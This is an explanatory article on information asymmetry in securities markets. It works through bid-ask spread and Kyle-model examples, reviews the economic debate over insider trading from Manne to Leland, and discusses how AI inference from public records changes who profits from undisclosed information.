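# AI inference and information asymmetry in financial markets

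## What it means for one trader to know more than another

Information asymmetry in financial markets means that some traders know more than others about what a security, such as a share or a bond, is worth. It affects the security's price, the cost of trading it and ordinary investors' willingness to trade at all, and it is the reason governments have insider-trading laws. The best-informed traders have long been corporate insiders (directors, officers and others whose position gives them access to a company's undisclosed facts) and professional investors who can afford research. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because current systems can read company filings, satellite images and payment records in bulk and use them to estimate facts that a company has not yet announced. In principle, anyone with this material and a good enough model can make such estimates, but it is much less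 clear who will make them first and at whose expense they will profit.

A hypothetical retailer has closed its books for the quarter. Its finance chief knows the sales figure, which everyone else will learn when the company publishes its results in three weeks. Each share will be worth $110 if sales were strong and $90 if they were weak. Outsiders think the two equally likely, so the shares trade at about $100, but the finance chief knows that sales were strong.

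### The market maker's problem

An investor who wants to trade at once usually deals with a market maker, a dealer who offers to sell a share at one price (the ask) and buy it at a lower one (the bid). The gap between the two prices is the bid-ask spread. Part of it covers the dealer's running costs, but part would exist even if those costs were zero.

Some of the dealer's customers are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value, such as needing cash for a house deposit or having a bonus to invest. *Noise* (Black, 1986) uses the term more broadly, for people who trade on worthless signals as if they were information. Other customers are informed traders, who trade on knowledge that is not yet in the price. The dealer cannot tell them apart. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), the noise traders' orders hide the insider's. The finance chief would gladly buy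 at $100 but would never sell at that price, so the people keenest to trade with the dealer may be those who know more. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

Suppose one order in five comes from the finance chief, or from friends who have heard the figure, and the other four come from noise traders who are as likely to buy as to sell. Of every 100 orders, 60 would be purchases after a strong quarter (20 from informed traders and 40 from noise traders) and 40 would be purchases after a weak one. A purchase therefore raises the chance of a strong quarter from 50% to 60%. A share worth $110 after a strong quarter and $90 after a weak one is then worth $102 on average, so the dealer asks $102 and, by the same reasoning, bids $98. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, derived this kind of spread for a dealer who has no costs and earns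 zero expected profit because of competition.

The informed traders' profit comes from the noise traders. If the dealer held those quotes for 100 orders, the 20 informed buyers would each gain $8, or $160 in all. Among the noise traders, 40 would buy at $102 and gain $8 each by luck, while 40 would sell at $98 a share worth $110 and lose $12 each. Their net loss is $160, an average of $2 an order, which is half the spread. The dealer breaks even. The $160 is the information rent, the profit that traders earn from knowing something others do not. According to a 1971 article published under the name Bagehot, which *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes, a dealer can survive only if gains from customers who merely need to trade exceed losses to customers with information.

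The price nonetheless becomes more accurate, because the dealer revises the quotes after each order. One buy order moves the dealer's estimate from $100 to $102. A sell order straight afterwards would bring it back to $100, but when the company's sales are strong, buy orders outnumber sell orders in the long run. The estimate reaches about $109.66 once there have been ten more buy orders than sell orders, which takes 50 orders on average. The company's announcement may then hardly move the share price, because the dealer has already inferred the undisclosed news from the imbalance of orders.

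### Why a more accurate price can cost more to trade at

Liquidity is, roughly, the ability to trade without moving the price. Two signs of it are a narrow spread and a small price impact, which is how far the price moves for each unit traded. Price impact is lambda (λ) in Kyle's model and $2 for the first share in the example. Price informativeness, by contrast, is how much of what can be known about a security's value is already in its price.

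Liquidity and price informativeness can move in opposite directions. If nobody traded on the sales figure, the dealer could quote a single price of $100 and noise traders would lose nothing on average, but the price would stay $10 wrong for three weeks. If informed orders rise from one in five to two in five, the market becomes less liquid, because the dealer must ask $104 and bid $96, which doubles the spread to $8. But the price becomes more informative, because the estimate passes $109.66 after about 12 or 13 orders instead of 50. Black similarly argued that the noise trading that makes a market liquid also makes its prices less efficient. In Kyle's model, however, the insider trades proportionally more when noise trading increases, so informativeness does not change.

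The trade-off between accuracy and liquidity depends on how the information arrives. If the retailer published its sales today, the price would go to $110 at once and the dealer would no longer risk trading with a better-informed customer, so accuracy and liquidity would improve together. Foucault, Pagano and Roell (2013), in *Market Liquidity*, draw this contrast between news that reaches a market through an announcement and news that reaches it through trading pressure. Accuracy and liquidity can also fail together. Glosten and Milgrom point out that when there are too many informed traders and noise traders can stay away, there may be no pair of quotes at which the dealer breaks even. Trade then stops, and the dealer can no longer learn from orders.

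Not every informed order hurts dealers in the end. *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability* (Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin, 2026) weighs dealers' losses from adverse selection against the benefit of informed trading, which brings the price closer to value and leaves dealers' later quotes less exposed.

### Being told, collecting and inferring

A trader can come to know the retailer's sales early in three ways, and they differ in cost, in precision and in law.

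One way for a trader to know more than another is to be told. A company's finance chief learns a figure, such as quarterly earnings, from the accounts department, and a friend learns it from the finance chief. Being told takes no skill, costs nothing and gives the exact number.

Collecting data that reveal the figure takes work. An analyst might use satellite photographs to count cars in the retailer's car parks, buy card-payment records from a vendor, or visit a supplier and ask how orders are running. Investors call the photographs and payment records alternative data, meaning data about a company from sources other than its own reports. Such data give only an estimate, since some customers walk to the shop and some pay in cash.

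A trader can infer a fact without observing anything new. The retailer's last annual report gives its floor space and debts, its website shows how heavily it is discounting, and a supplier that reports earlier has already published its own sales. A careful reader who combines these may conclude that the quarter was probably strong. This conclusion is an inferred fact, meaning an undisclosed fact that a trader has worked out, with some error, from lawfully available information.

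Theory has always allowed that reading public documents can make someone an informed trader. Glosten and Milgrom remark that their "insiders" may simply be people who are particularly skilled at processing public information. Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic (2019), in *Disclosure Processing Costs, Investors' Information Choice, and Equity Market Outcomes*, explain why this skill has value. An investor must learn that a disclosure exists, extract it from the report, and work out what it implies for the value of the company. The paper calls the costs of these steps awareness, acquisition and integration costs. Someone who takes all three steps knows something that others with access to the same document do not, so more disclosure need not make investors equally informed. Pagano, in *Financial Disclosure and Market Transparency*, models a market in which "speculators" process information well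 and trade purely to exploit that ability, while "hedgers" process it badly. When the speculators hold back, the hedgers do too, and the price falls.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, offers a good test for separating collection from inference. An investor who visits a supplier and finds strong orders has an observation that the published record did not contain, while one who finds a subtle pattern in public reports has a better interpretation of that record. Some cases are harder to classify. Anyone can see the retailer's online prices today, but a trader who has saved them every morning for two years has a record that someone starting now may be unable to rebuild.

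A market maker with an ask of $102 loses $8 on each share sold to a buyer who knows that sales were strong, whether that buyer heard it from the finance chief, counted cars or read the annual report closely. How the buyer learned it does matter legally. US law restricts trading on material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important, but under the mosaic theory an analyst may combine public information with immaterial nonpublic information to reach a material conclusion.

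### Where AI enters

AI lowers the cost of turning collected data into estimates. A satellite photograph of a car park is of little use until somebody counts the cars, and a fund that uses a model to count them can follow hundreds of retailers instead of a handful. But the fund still has to pay for the photographs, and vendors still decide who may buy card records. If a vendor sells its records to only one fund, a rival can't use its better model on them.

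Inference changes more here because the material is already public and nearly all the work was in reading it. News can be free to access but hard to understand, especially when its meaning depends on negation, conditional statements or legal qualifiers. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) concludes that a language model creates value for a trader only if it cuts the cost of turning text into usable probabilities by more than competing investors do. AI agents, which gather information, decide and act over many steps with little human direction, can also choose which documents to look for.

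The cost of processing information does not fall equally across the three steps that Blankespoor and colleagues distinguish. A model that can find a loan condition in a 100-page filing within seconds may still give it the wrong weight in an investment judgment. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, argue that generative AI moves the cost of processing from finding information to integrating it. If they are right, traders who build better systems around a model can still have an advantage when everyone can rent the same model.

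AI barely affects the advantage of being told something directly. The finance chief's figure sits in an internal ledger that no outside model can read, and it is exact, while every inference carries some error. But AI can reduce what the figure is worth. If outsiders' inferences have already moved the price from $100 to $107, the finance chief's friend can make at most $3 a share instead of $10.

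There is also a ceiling on inference that better models do not raise. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, who studies what outsiders can deduce from an organisation's public traces, separates the quality of the reader from the content of the record:

$$\text{Accuracy} = L \times RA + G$$

$L$, the leakage rate, is the share of questions whose answers the public record states or entails. $RA$ is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $G$ is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by guessing when the record doesn't settle them. Suppose an outsider has ten questions about the retailer and the record settles four. A model that answers three of the four correctly, and guesses one of the other six correctly, scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1, or 40%. A perfect reader with the same luck would score 50%. Scoring higher without better luck would require new facts, which somebody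 would have to collect or leak.

When AI makes inference easier, investors may even have less reason to collect new information. In Shimao's account, an investor whose AI already infers likely sales from published reports revises the forecast less after hearing from the supplier, and so trades less on what the supplier said. The price then reflects less newly discovered information but more of the analysis of public records, which helps investors who could not have done that analysis themselves. Whether AI has made a price more informative therefore depends partly on which investor is using it.

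### Erosion and entrenchment

An information advantage erodes if the profits from it (information rents) shrink and uninformed traders lose less. It becomes entrenched if those profits persist or shift to a few owners of models and data.

In the retailer example, suppose nobody trades on the finance chief's figure, but the public record supports an inference that is right 85% of the time, and it points to a strong quarter. If a single fund can draw the inference and places one in five orders, the dealer asks $101.40 and bids $98.60. The fund expects to make $5.60 a share, and noise traders lose $1.40 an order on average. If everyone can draw the inference, including the dealer, and nothing else changes, the share opens at $107, nobody earns a rent, and there is no adverse selection to widen the spread.

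Both halves of the definition of erosion matter. Rents would also shrink if wide spreads drove noise traders out of the market, since informed traders would have nobody to profit from, but the traders who left would hardly be better off. A change in who collects the rent is not erosion either. A noise trader who used to lose $2 an order to the finance chief's friends and now loses $2 an order to a fund with a superior model is no better off.

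Rents cannot disappear entirely as long as research costs something. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices immediately revealed everything that costly research could uncover, nobody would do the research. Blankespoor and colleagues apply this argument to company reports. Erosion therefore means that rents fall towards the cost of the research, while entrenchment means that they stay above it because rivals cannot obtain the data or match the model.

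Prices reveal some of what traders learn from analysis, which can erode the advantage of having more computing power. Extra computing power helps a trader only to the extent that it uncovers something not already evident from the price and the trader's own information, and Shimao sets out conditions under which this gain falls as more competitors adopt strong AI. Lower processing costs also have two opposing effects on liquidity. They create more informed traders, whose competition improves liquidity, but they also make each order more likely to come from someone who knows more, which reduces it. Blankespoor and colleagues conclude from the theory that liquidity is lowest when processing costs are in the middle of their range. Falling costs could therefore make trading more expensive for uninformed traders before making it cheaper.

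If the single fund keeps trading, its purchases will also bring the retailer's share close to $107 before the results come out. By publication day the price will be much the same as if everyone had made the inference at the start, so an accurate price is not enough to tell which outcome occurred. The two outcomes differ in how much noise traders paid along the way and who received the money.

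## 1966 to 1992: The argument over whether trading on private knowledge helps markets

For 25 years, the argument over who should profit from superior knowledge was mostly about corporate insiders. In 1961, a ruling by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, made insider trading a central issue in securities law. Henry Manne, an American law professor, set the lasting terms of the debate in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. He thought that nobody had a coherent theory of why the law should restrict insider trading, and that the practice did more good than harm.

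### Manne's defence of the insider

Manne denied that insider trading does other investors any significant harm. He argued that someone who sells shares to pay for a house would have sold them that day anyway, so an insider who buys them takes nothing from the seller. If earlier insider purchases have raised the price, the seller does better. In the retailer example, only some sellers do better. A noise trader who sells in the third week, after a long run of informed buying, may get nearly $110 for a share that would otherwise have fetched $100. One who sells on the first morning gets only $98, and noise traders as a group still lose what the insiders gain. Uneasy Money's *Henry Manne and the Dubious Case for Insider Trading* (2018) objects that Manne begged the question, since he counted a loss as direct harm only where theft or fraud had caused it.

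His argument about prices was simpler. Insiders buy when shares are underpriced and sell when they are overpriced, so their trades move the price closer to what the shares are worth. Accurate prices then help investors decide which companies deserve capital, and help bidders and boards judge managers. This assumes that insiders trade heavily enough for prices to reflect what they know. Laffont and Maskin (1990), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market*, considered an informed trader large enough to move the price, who can therefore choose how much the price reveals and may prefer to reveal little.

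The book's boldest argument was that insider trading could pay executives for innovation. A company agrees salaries before anyone knows what a manager will invent, and an idea is hard to value even afterwards. An executive whose new product will lift the shares from $100 to $110 can buy 1,000 of them before the announcement and make $10,000, without anyone negotiating what the idea was worth. Manne held this view for the rest of his career. Truth on the Market's *Manne on insider trading as compensation* (2011) reproduces the abstract of a late paper in which he still called insider trading a "unique compensation device" that could encourage a culture of innovation.

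### Fairness, incentives and the 1983 restatement

Many critics thought insider trading was simply unfair, which was also the US Congress's stated reason for regulating it in 1934. Defenders replied that someone is better informed in almost every trade, and nobody proposes to forbid them all. In 1979 the legal scholar Victor Brudney made a narrower objection, to advantages that other investors cannot lawfully overcome, however hard they work, such as access to the finance chief's ledger. His objection does not cover counting the retailer's customers, because an outsider can do that too.

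Other critics attacked the argument about pay. A friend of the finance chief can buy shares as easily as the executive who developed the product, so the reward does not go only to the person who earned it. Insiders can also profit from bad news by selling before it comes out. A manager who is allowed to do this has less reason to avoid failure, and may prefer risky projects because he can profit from large price swings in either direction if he knows about them in advance. The manager may also delay an announcement to finish trading.

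Dennis Carlton and Daniel Fischel restated Manne's case as a question about contracts in *The Regulation of Insider Trading* (1983). Their economic definition of insider trading covered all "trading by parties who are better informed than their trading partners". They asked whether a company's shareholders or its managers should own the right to trade on its information, and saw no reason for the law to give every company the same answer. If managers value the right more than it costs shareholders, the two sides can agree to exchange it for lower salaries. Trading also lets managers adjust their own rewards as events unfold, without renegotiating each time, and it can convey news that a company would rather not announce. For example, an oil company that has made a find may want to buy the neighbouring land before disclosing it, and its insiders' purchases can raise the share price without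 revealing why.

They answered the worry about bad news by pointing out that managers work in teams, which makes it hard for one of them to damage the company unnoticed. Their best evidence was that few companies had banned insider trading themselves. If the practice hurt shareholders, they reasoned, shareholders would pay less for shares in companies that allowed it, and companies would forbid it without the SEC requiring it.

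### Foreknowledge and discovery

Manne had assumed that it is useful for knowledge to reach the price sooner. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that this depends on what people do with the knowledge. He separated foreknowledge, which means learning early something that everyone will learn in due course, from discovery, which means finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden. Learning tomorrow's weather today is foreknowledge, and finding out the properties of a new alloy is discovery. The retailer's sales figure is foreknowledge because it will come out anyway.

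Hirshleifer's example is a community that lives on corn. Everyone has 100 units this year. Next year everyone will have 200 units if conditions are good, which has a probability of 60%, and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim that pays one unit in a bad year costs 0.5, because corn will be scarcer then.

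Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. That person sells 80 bad-year claims, which will be worthless, for 40 units of today's corn, and uses the corn to buy 133 more good-year claims. Next year this person has 333 units instead of 200, and the neighbours together have 133 fewer.

If everyone learns at once that next year will be good, the good-year claim rises to 0.5 and the bad-year claim falls to zero. Nobody can gain by trading, since everyone owns the same claims and knows the same facts, so everyone still has 100 units this year and 200 next year. Hirshleifer concluded that the community as a whole should pay nothing for this information, though one person would pay a great deal to have it alone.

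Any money that traders spend on such knowledge is therefore a loss to the group. In the retailer example, the information rent over 100 orders was $160. If a fund spends $70 on satellite photographs to collect it, the fund gains $90, the noise traders lose $160, and the traders as a group lose $70. Two funds competing for the same $160 might each spend $70 for an even chance of winning it, so together they would spend $140 to determine which of them collects it.

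The result changes when people can act on the knowledge. In Hirshleifer's model, each person can give up a unit of corn now to grow more for either a good year or a bad one. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they all switch to the right crop and the community gains. But if one person learns it secretly, nobody switches, not even that person, who does better by producing bad-year claims and selling them at the old price. The community benefits only when the news gets out, though informed traders have a reason to spread it once they have bought, because they want the price to move.

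Discoveries can be far more useful than foreknowledge, but the profit from trading on them is also a poor guide to their value. Hirshleifer used the example of Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and earned little from the patent. Whitney could in principle have speculated on cotton, land and shipping, since he knew before anyone else what the machine would do. Hirshleifer found no necessary link between how much an invention is worth to society and how far it moves prices. A minor change in locomotives might shift a railway's route and greatly alter land values along both the old route and the new one. The inventor's own wealth also limits how much he can bet. Both points count against Manne's view that trading profits are a good way to pay innovators.

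### Why a price cannot reveal everything

Hirshleifer assumed that the informed person's trades did not change market prices. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz worked out what happens when trading reveals the information, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In their model, the future value of a share has two parts. Any trader can learn one part by paying a fixed cost, and nobody can learn the other. Traders who pay are informed, and the rest see only the price. Suppose at first that only information moves the price. If some traders pay, their orders move the price until everyone else can infer what they know from it for free. Each informed trader is too small to affect the price, so each would do better to stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price reveals nothing, and a trader who did pay would be the only one who knew. Unless the research is too expensive to be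 worth doing, no number of informed traders is stable, which is the paradox in the paper's title.

Grossman and Stiglitz remove this problem by letting the supply of shares vary at random, so that a high price might mean good news or only that few shares are for sale. Uninformed traders then learn some, but not all, of the private information from the price. As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. The proportion of informed traders settles where the gain from being informed equals its cost.

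Where some traders pay and others do not, their equations reduce to a short formula for price informativeness:

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

$\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part of the value. It is 0 if the price reveals nothing about that part and 1 if it reveals everything. $c$ is the cost of research, $a$ is how strongly traders dislike risk, and $n$ is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part.

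Suppose the two parts vary equally, so that $n$ is 1, and research costs $1,000. Traders would pay about $50 to avoid a coin toss for $1,000, which makes $a$ equal to 0.0001. Price informativeness is then 0.78, and with a suitable amount of noise, 30% of traders pay for research. If the cost halves to $500, the share rises to 47% and informativeness to 0.89. Once the cost falls to about $120, everybody pays and informativeness is about 0.98. Cheaper research thus leads to more informed traders and a more accurate price. In this example it also reduces total spending on research, from an average of $300 a trader to $233 and then about $120.

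The formula contains no term for noise because two effects cancel exactly. A noisier market hides more of what informed traders know, but this makes research more profitable and draws more traders into it. If research is so cheap that nearly everyone in the model is informed, nearly everyone agrees about what the share is worth and has little reason to trade. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that markets whose prices reveal a great deal are likely to be thin. They left open whether accurate prices are good for society, the question Hirshleifer had raised.

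### Investors who stay away and analysts who give up

Manne's claim that insiders harm nobody assumes that other investors will take part regardless. In *Insider Trading in a Rational Expectations Economy*, Ausubel (1990) modeled people who first decide how much to invest in a company and later trade its shares. If outsiders expect insiders to take advantage of them in the trading, they invest less at the start, and insiders may lose more from this than they gain by trading.

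Ausubel's result is that a legal ban on insider trading can benefit everyone, insiders included. As a made-up example, suppose insiders earn $5 on every $100 that outsiders invest. If outsiders trust the market, they invest $1,000 and the insiders earn $50. If outsiders expect to lose $20 to insider trading, they invest only $500, and the insiders earn $45, which is $25 from the investment plus the $20 from trading. Both groups are worse off. The insiders would like to promise not to trade, but nobody believes them, because once the money is in, trading brings them an extra $20. A legal ban makes the promise believable.

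Fishman and Hagerty (1992), in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*, disputed Manne's claim that insider trading makes prices more accurate, which even his opponents had largely accepted. In their model, analysts can pay for a rough estimate of a share's value, while an insider gets a better estimate free. All of them trade through a dealer, as in Kyle's model. Analysts earn less when they compete with someone better informed, so some stop doing research.

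In their equations, an insider who knows a share's exact value can make its price less accurate. Suppose the value varies around $100 with a standard deviation of $10, an analyst's estimate has a typical error of $10, and research costs $3,800. Noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Without an insider, nine analysts follow the company, each expecting to earn about $3,900 before costs, and the price removes 75% of the uncertainty about value (measured by its variance). If the insider traded and all nine analysts stayed, the price would remove 80% of the uncertainty, but each analyst would earn only about $2,600 before costs. Four analysts therefore drop out, and with the remaining five and the insider, the price removes 73% of the uncertainty, compared with 75% without the insider.

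Competition among informed traders puts information into prices. A single well-informed trader trades less to avoid moving the price, but several traders with similar knowledge all try to profit from it at once. Fishman and Hagerty found that, for a given total amount of information, the price is most accurate when the information is spread evenly among traders.

Fishman and Hagerty set out several limits to their result. Their model suggests that the damage falls mainly on large companies that many analysts follow. At a small company with a single analyst, the insider replaces the analyst and the price becomes more accurate. If some analysts can do research at lower cost than others, fewer of them leave, and insider trading may again make the price more accurate. Insider trading also made prices more accurate in an earlier model by Thomas George, in which traders ignore their own effect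 on prices. Fishman and Hagerty thought it more realistic to assume that traders take this effect into account, since insiders often trade in quantities that move the market. They cited a study of 320 people whom the SEC had prosecuted. On the days when those people traded, their orders made up 41.7% of the volume on average, although the median was 11.3%.

### Leland's account of who gains and who loses

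In *Insider Trading* (1992), Leland put both sides' arguments into one model. In it, an insider knows the future share price exactly. Outside investors, who dislike risk, see only the current price and try to learn from it. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A firm decides how many new shares to issue, and so how much to invest, based on the price it can get. Leland chose figures that resemble the US stock market, including annual price volatility of 20%, and compared the model market with one where insider trading is banned.

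The table gives his results for a firm whose investment does not respond to its share price. The amounts are on a scale where the expected future price of a share is 1, and he adjusted them for risk.

| Group | Effect of allowing insider trading |
|---|---|
| Insiders | Gain, because they know the future price |
| Owners of firms that issue shares | Gain: the value of their proceeds rises from 0.920 to 0.940 |
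| Outside investors | Lose: their benefit from investing falls by more than half |
| Noise traders | Lose: their trading cost rises from 0.0093 to 0.0197 |
| Everyone together | Lose slightly: the total falls from 0.9508 to 0.9501 |

Owners gain because the average share price rises. Insider trading reveals part of the news earlier, so outsiders who buy shares face less remaining risk and will pay more for them. *Insider Trading, Investment, and Liquidity* attributes the higher average investment by firms in Leland's model to the same reduction in risk. Outsiders still end up worse off because, on average, they own more shares before poor returns and fewer before good ones.

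In Leland's model, the overall loss becomes a gain if investment responds even slightly to the price. It is enough for the firm to issue about 0.6% more shares when the price rises by 10%. More money then goes to better projects, and this benefit outweighs the losses to outsiders and noise traders. Leland warned that the model, which has only two dates, may overstate the value of learning things early.

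He also pointed out that a company's managers already know what its insiders know, so insiders' trades may raise the share price without giving the managers a new reason to invest. Trades by an outside investor who knows something the managers do not can improve the managers' decisions. Leland therefore thought it made economic sense for the law to treat corporate insiders more strictly than informed outsiders.

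These models also weaken Carlton and Fischel's claim that shareholders would ban harmful trading themselves. In a version of Leland's model where the firm's original owners are also its outside investors, the owners gain slightly from insider trading and would vote to keep it, while noise traders may lose more than the owners gain. Fishman and Hagerty found another reason shareholders might not ban harmful trading. Shareholders can recover their losses to an insider by paying the insider a lower salary, but they cannot recover their losses to analysts, so they may welcome an insider who drives analysts away. Part of the harm from a less accurate price falls on others, such as a competitor who uses the price to judge demand.

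### When outsiders can infer what insiders know

Manne and the modellers after him mostly assumed that corporate insiders had knowledge others could not match. If outsiders can infer much of that knowledge from lawful sources, as AI increasingly allows, some of their conclusions weaken and others apply to different people.

Manne's argument about prices weakens when outsiders can infer the news, because insiders can add only what the price does not already reflect. In the earlier case where everyone, including the dealer, infers the retailer's quarter correctly 85% of the time, the share opens at $107 or $93. After a strong quarter, an insider makes $3 a share if the outsiders were right and $17 if they were wrong. The average is $5.10, compared with $10 when outsiders knew nothing. Half of the $5.10 comes from the 15% of quarters in which the outsiders were wrong, which are also when insider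 trading corrects the price most. Insider trading also makes even less sense as a form of pay than before, since the reward would depend mainly on how badly other people had guessed.

Fishman and Hagerty's objection also weakens. If analysts' typical error in the earlier example falls from $10 to $5 at the same cost, eight analysts follow the company without an insider and six with one. The price removes 84% of the uncertainty in the first case and 83% in the second, so allowing the insider makes little difference. But in their equations, the best-informed trader need not work for the company. A fund whose AI model reads the public record far better than its rivals' models, at little extra cost per company, could drive out other analysts just as an insider does. Whether the price became less accurate would then depend on how widely good models were available. Fishman and Hagerty also assume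 that analysts make independent errors. If analysts all rented the same AI system, they would share many of its mistakes, and these would not average out in the price.

Ausubel's argument also applies to a fund with a superior model. Ordinary investors will put in less money if they expect to lose to the fund, just as they would if they expected to lose to the finance chief. His remedy may not work in this case, though, because a law that stops only corporate insiders from trading does not reassure investors about the fund.

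Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts more accurate prices if the cost of research falls for everyone. If it falls for only one firm, the outcome is closer to Fishman and Hagerty's example, in which one trader is much better informed than the others. The paradox remains in either case, because even cheap inference costs money.

Hirshleifer's distinction between foreknowledge and discovery is probably the most useful for judging AI inference. Working out a sales figure before it is published is foreknowledge, so doing it faster mostly determines who profits from the information. Inferring that a company's accounts cannot be right is closer to discovery, since the company may never admit it.

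Leland preferred informed outsiders because they might tell a company something new. But a company already knows its own undisclosed sales figures, so someone who infers them and trades gives its managers no more guidance than the finance chief's own trades would. Any benefit has to come through other people who act on the share price, such as lenders, suppliers and competitors.

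## 1985 to 1996: Models of how informed traders move prices

Fishman and Hagerty's finding that an insider can make prices less accurate depends on a theory of how orders move prices, which two papers published in 1985 supplied. Glosten and Milgrom explain the bid-ask spread with a model in which a dealer posts a bid and an ask, and customers then arrive one at a time to buy or sell a single share. Kyle explains price impact with a model in which traders choose how much to buy or sell, and the dealer sets one price after seeing the total.

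### Posted quotes and the share of informed customers

In the retailer example, where 20% of customers know whether the share is worth $110 or $90, the dealer asks $102 and bids $98. Suppose instead that 30% know. Out of 100 customers, 15 informed ones buy on average, and the dealer loses the difference between 110 and the ask on each. Of the 70 noise traders, 35 buy, and the dealer gains the difference between the ask and 100 on each. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model breaks even when

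$$15 \times (110 - \text{ask}) = 35 \times (\text{ask} - 100)$$

The ask therefore rises to $103, and by the same reasoning the bid falls to $97.

The wider spread does not last as long, because the dealer's estimate passes $109.66 after about 23 orders instead of 50. The spread narrows as the estimate rises, and in the 20% case it has fallen from $4 to about 28 cents by the time the estimate reaches $109.66. Glosten and Milgrom proved that the number of trades multiplied by the square of the average spread has an upper limit, which does not depend on how many customers are informed. If the spread starts wider, it must therefore become narrower later as long as trading continues.

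Their model also offers a way to tell adverse selection from a dealer's ordinary costs. A dealer who adds 10 cents to cover costs sells 10 cents above the estimated value and buys 10 cents below it, so recorded prices bounce between the two. A spread that comes only from adverse selection produces no bounce, because each purchase gives the dealer information and the estimate stays higher afterwards.

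Trading continues only if noise traders accept the spread. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, a share is worth $1 or $11, and noise traders value it at anywhere from zero to twice its expected value. Suppose the chance of $11 is 20%, so the expected value is $3. If 20% of customers are informed, the dealer can break even with an ask of about $4.08. If 30% are informed, no ask lets the dealer break even, because raising it drives away too many noise traders. The dealer would still buy at about $1.98, so customers could sell but not buy.

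### Kyle's insider

An informed customer who can trade only one share has little to decide. Kyle let the insider choose any quantity. A larger order earns the insider's margin on more shares but also reveals more of what the insider knows.

In the one-period version, the share's value $v$ is normally distributed with mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. Noise traders' orders total $u$, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. The insider knows $v$ and submits an order $x$ without seeing $u$. The dealer sees only the sum, $y = x + u$, and competition forces the price to equal the best estimate of $v$ given $y$.

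Suppose the dealer uses a straight-line rule, $p = p_0 + \lambda y$, where $\lambda$ is price impact. Noise orders average zero, so the insider expects to pay $p_0 + \lambda x$ and to earn

$$(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$$

The insider's expected profit is largest when $x = (v - p_0)/(2\lambda)$. The insider therefore buys half the quantity that would push the price to $v$.

The dealer's best choice of $\lambda$ is the covariance of $v$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $y$. With the insider's order put in, this becomes

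$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v^2/(2\lambda)}{\sigma_v^2/(4\lambda^2) + \sigma_u^2} \quad\text{which gives}\quad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

Suppose the retailer's share value has a standard deviation of $10 and noise orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Price impact is then $0.0005 per share ordered, so an order for 10,000 shares moves the price by $5. An insider who knows that the share is worth $110 buys 10,000 shares, expecting to pay $105 each and make $50,000. Buying 5,000 would earn more per share but only $37,500 in total, and buying 20,000 would raise the expected price to $110 and earn nothing. The insider's average profit over all possible values is $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, which is also $50,000.

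Substituting $\lambda$ into the insider's order gives $x = (\sigma_u/\sigma_v)(v - p_0)$, which has the same variance as the noise traders' orders. Half the variance of the total order is therefore information and half is noise, so the dealer can remove only half the variance of $v$. Extra noise trading leaves price informativeness unchanged in Kyle's model because the insider's order grows in proportion to $\sigma_u$.

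The noise traders' orders push the price against them by $\lambda u$, so on average they lose $\lambda\sigma_u^2$, which becomes the insider's profit.

Kyle showed that this is the only equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules. Monteiro and Tourky (2026) proved in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* that it is the only equilibrium of any kind. Economists widely use estimates of $\lambda$ to measure market illiquidity, and a second equilibrium would have made those estimates hard to interpret. However, the result depends on the normal distribution.

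Their proof also shows that noise traders' expected loss can't exceed $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, whatever the insider does. If $m$ is the dealer's best estimate of the value $v$ after seeing the orders, then $2m - v$ has the same variance as $v$. Its covariance with the noise traders' orders is twice their expected loss. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so twice the loss can't exceed $\sigma_v\sigma_u$. These steps use only the fact that noise orders are unrelated to the share's value, so the same limit holds for any number of informed traders in a single round of trading.

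Kyle found that an insider who can trade continuously until the announcement buys or sells gradually, like a buyer who pays each seller only what that seller will accept. The expected profit is $\sigma_v\sigma_u$, or $100,000 for the retailer, which is double the profit from a single round, and the price reaches the true value by the end. Price impact stays constant throughout, because if it were going to fall, the insider could push the price far from the true value and then trade back at less cost, and if it were going to rise, the insider would trade on all the information at once.

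Kerry Back and Shmuel Baruch later linked the two 1985 models by letting the informed customer in Glosten and Milgrom's model choose when to trade. When noise traders arrive often and each trade is small, the outcome is close to that of Kyle's continuous market, and the bid-ask spread is about twice $\lambda$ times the order size (Vives 2009, *Information and Learning in Markets*).

### Rivals with the same knowledge

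Now suppose that $N$ traders all know $v$. Each takes the others' orders as given and buys $(v - p_0)/((N+1)\lambda)$. Together they buy a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of the quantity that would push the price all the way to $v$, compared with half for a single insider. The dealer's equation then gives

$$\text{total profit} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{N+1}\,\sigma_v\sigma_u$$

and the price removes a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of the uncertainty.

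| Informed traders | Total profit | Profit for each | Uncertainty the price removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $47,140 | $23,570 | 67% |
| 4 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 80% |
| 9 | $30,000 | $3,333 | 90% |
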